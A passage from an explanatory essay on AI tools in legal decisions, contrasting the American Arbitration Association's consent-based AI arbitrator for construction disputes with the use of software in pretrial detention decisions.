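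The American Arbitration Association's "AI arbitrator" is a clearer case of consent. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025 the association and its international centre, AAA-ICDR (2025), opened the tool to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both sides must agree to its use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) reported in February that the tool was still limited to documents-only construction cases.

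According to an AAA-ICDR product sheet (2025), the organisation's arbitration software analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a trained arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and issues. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) gives a similar account. Review before the award is issued matters because American courts can rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. If the arbitrator misses a mistake in the draft, the losing side may have to accept it.

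The association, which sells the service, forecasts time savings starting at about 20 to 25 per cent and cost savings starting at about 35 per cent, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*. The modest time saving could mean that arbitrators will still read the documents, but if it refers to the length of the whole case, it is weak evidence of how carefully they check the draft.

Two building companies can choose this service with lawyers' advice and go elsewhere if they dislike it. The 21-year-old could hardly consent in the same way if refusing meant waiting two more nights in jail for a judge. An appeal would also do little to protect him if he had to wait for it in a cell.

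A county could avoid this by letting software release people but never detain them. Manchanda and colleagues describe a partly similar process already used in Harris County, in which pretrial staff identify people eligible for release and a magistrate can approve it without a hearing. The 21-year-old might go home within the hour if his record were accurate. With the outdated charge still on it, he would see a judge instead, which would take longer but let him explain that prosecutors had dropped the charge.
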